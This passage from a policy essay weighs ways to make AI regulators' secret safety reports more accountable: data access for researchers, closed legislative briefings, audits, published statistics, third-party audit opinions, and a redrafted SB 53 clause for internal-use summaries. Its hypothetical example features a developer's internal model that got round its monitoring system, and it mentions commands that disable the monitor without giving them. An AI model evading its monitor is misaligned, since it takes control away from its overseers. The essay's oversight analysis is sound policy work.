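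Morten had already developed this idea for drug trials with Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale. Their 2021 paper, *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, describes the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Later research found signs of the danger in data that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Outside scientists couldn't look for those signs at the time because they didn't have the data.

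Canada's drug regulator already gives researchers this kind of access. Health Canada publishes companies' trial data with trade secrets removed, and it lets approved researchers see the trade secrets too for noncommercial work on health or safety. One academic group used the published data to show that regulators in Canada, the United States and elsewhere had approved the opioid OxyContin without evaluating the risks of misuse and addiction.

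Companies sometimes voluntarily share data under restrictions. Between 2014 and 2018, Johnson & Johnson shared the results of more than 200 clinical trials through a Yale University project that used contracts and a secure server. The project led to at least a dozen scientific papers, and Morten and Kapczynski report no evidence that competitors misused the data.

AI developers have more reason to refuse than drug companies do, because patents can protect a drug after its trial data comes out, but a training method may have no protection except secrecy. Independent reviewers would also be hard to find, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Preparing the documents would also cost money. In 2001 the FDA estimated that redacting the safety and efficacy data in one application to test a new drug would cost about $124,000.

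The contracts could also protect the agency from criticism. Morten suggests that an agreement might let the agency review a researcher's work before publication. For AI, that review should have a short deadline, and the agency should be able to remove only protected secrets. Otherwise, it could delay a paper that criticized its decisions.

Morten argues that most major federal regulators can already disclose trade secrets if they take the right preparatory steps, because their founding statutes allow it. He acknowledges that most scholars seem to assume the opposite. He responds to the fear that companies will stop cooperating mainly by arguing that regulators can compel them to. CAISI can't compel cooperation, so it would need either developers' consent or a new statute.

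### Briefing legislators in private

Legislators could oversee an agency by reading its secret reports without publishing them. A law could require the agency to brief named committees every three months and let their members read the full reports in a closed room. Congress's intelligence committees have overseen secret programmes in a similar way since the 1970s. This would require only secure rooms, trained staff and some of members' time.

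But legislators who learn about a problem may be unable to tell anyone. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. The public learned about the surveillance programme two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. A briefing law for AI should therefore let a committee publish its verdict on the agency's work, with only protected details removed.

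Private briefings also can't replace publication of the rules, because members can't openly debate a text that only some of them have read. In their September letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups wrote that policymakers needed "full access" to the White House framework while writing AI laws.

Briefing Congress would probably not stop developers from volunteering for federal tests, because FOIA's exemptions already don't let agencies withhold information from it. California would have to do more to reassure developers, since SB 53 has no confidentiality rules for legislators who receive a report.

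### Auditing the agency and counting its work

An auditor with access to secret files can publish conclusions about an agency without publishing the files. That is how the public learned that few companies were sharing information about cyber threats with the federal government. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether CAISI follows up on the flaws it finds. The Office of the National Cyber Director handled the request for the White House framework. It is part of the Executive Office of the President and has no inspector general, so Congress would probably have to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit it.

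The California State Auditor could examine how Cal OES handles AI reports. Its *Report 2019-103 Recommendation Responses* tracks earlier recommendations concerning the agency, including bills to make Cal OES, when it updates its plans, consult people who need extra help in an emergency.

Audits are slow, and auditors can't force anyone to act. CBS News reports that California agencies carry out about three-quarters of the audit recommendations they receive, but lawmakers enact only a quarter of those addressed to them. An audit could improve how Cal OES reads the reports it receives without persuading the Legislature to change what developers must report. Developers would have little reason to object to either kind of audit, as long as the auditors protected their documents.

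Publishing regular statistics would take less work. An agency could publish how many reports were due, how many arrived, how many were late or incomplete, and how often it took action. The EPA's figures show a long backlog without identifying any secret chemicals.

This works especially well for SB 53's summaries of internal-use risks, because large developers submit them on a schedule. If five developers each owe four summaries a year, Cal OES should receive 20. If it reports receiving only 17, the public can see that three are missing. The public can't check incident reports this way, because nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were.

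Cal OES might not publish the statistics on time. In early 2026 it was still writing its report on the 2017 fire season, according to LAist (2026). A bill would split such reports in two, with an account of the emergency response due within 180 days of the declaration (California Legislature, 2026). For AI reports, a quarterly table would be quicker to produce than a long annual document, and readers would notice a missing update sooner.

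### Letting outside auditors publish an opinion

Investors rely on financial auditors' opinions without seeing a company's private accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system for frontier AI. Auditors would examine secret documents, test models and interview staff. The public would get a summarized or redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version.

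The proposal defines four assurance levels to show how much trust an auditor's opinion deserves. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. A published opinion should therefore state its level, or readers may trust it too much.

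An opinion can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

The best objection to this system is that an auditor may go easy on a company that pays its fees. The six developers that promised the White House they would hire auditors will presumably choose their own. After Enron's accounting scandal, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also want standard contracts that let a company correct factual errors without controlling the conclusions. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, but these proposals would restrict such organisations too.

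Developers appear willing to accept audits, since six have already agreed to them. They may be less willing to let an auditor publish a bad result, so a voluntary programme should settle before the audit begins whether the auditor can do so.

An audit of a developer tests the regulator only indirectly, by giving people findings to compare with the regulator's conduct. If an auditor found that Larkfield had ignored its own safety rules, and Cal OES then did nothing, a legislator could ask why. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One member of its writing group now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, so people at both the regulator and a company covered by the law know the argument well.

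### A narrower clause for internal-use assessments

SB 53's blanket exemption for internal-use summaries is worth rewriting because those summaries may contain early warnings. According to the text in AGORA, large developers must already publish similar information in a transparency report when they release a model.

A narrower version could read as follows:

> 1. Within 30 days of receiving an internal-use summary, Cal OES shall publish the developer's name, the period covered, the types of risk assessed, whether any result exceeded a limit in the developer's published framework, and whether an outside evaluator took part. It may delay publishing a result for up to 90 days if earlier publication would help someone exploit an unrepaired flaw.
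> 2. Cal OES may withhold other passages only if releasing them would reveal a trade secret or create a specific danger to the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.
> 3. The developer shall mark each passage it wants withheld, give its reasons, and name a date or event after which those reasons will no longer apply. Protection ends at that point or after three years, whichever comes first, unless the developer justifies it again.
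> 4. Cal OES shall rule on each claim within 90 days and publish its reasons. If it rejects a claim, it shall wait 30 days before releasing the passage, so that the developer can go to court.
> 5. The chairs and vice-chairs of the responsible legislative committees may read the full summaries in private.
> 6. Every three months, Cal OES shall publish the number of summaries due, received, late, incomplete and acted on. A developer that made no assessment shall report that it made none.

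Suppose Larkfield's next summary covers the internal model that got round its monitoring system.

| Information | SB 53 now | Narrower clause |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield assessed whether the model could evade monitoring | Withheld | Released |
| The result exceeded Larkfield's own limit | Withheld | Released, possibly after a delay |
| How the monitor works | Withheld | Withheld while it remains a trade secret, with a new justification every three years |
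| Commands that disable the monitor | Withheld | Withheld until Larkfield fixes the flaw, with a new justification every three years |
| When Larkfield plans to launch the model | Withheld | Withheld until the launch |
| How many summaries led Cal OES to act | No duty to publish | Released every three months |

The Legislature would have to change other parts of SB 53. The law restricts internal-use reports to staff who need to see them, which would conflict with publishing any of their contents. The new clause should also override California's general public-records exemptions for the facts in its first paragraph. Otherwise, Cal OES could use one of those exemptions to withhold them.

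This clause doesn't need developers' consent, because the summaries are mandatory, but developers could respond by assessing less. SB 53 partly limits this, because a large developer must follow its own published framework. To do less, it might have to weaken the framework and publish a justification. A company could also set its limits so high that no result would exceed them. Readers could compare those limits with other developers' published frameworks, but this is hard when each company measures risk differently.

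Larkfield's best objection is that rivals would learn it had a powerful unreleased model. They wouldn't learn how Larkfield built it, and any delay in disclosure would make the news less useful to them, but the clause would still cost Larkfield some commercially valuable secrecy. That loss seems justified if it lets the public know that a company is using a model that exceeds the company's own safety limit.

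Enforcement would remain weak. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before amendments, according to the California State Assembly. A company might rather pay that than publish an alarming result. Cal OES would still receive only summaries, so it couldn't tell whether a developer had left out its worst findings. A stronger version would let the agency demand the full assessment. That would also give the State Auditor better evidence of whether Cal OES had responded properly.
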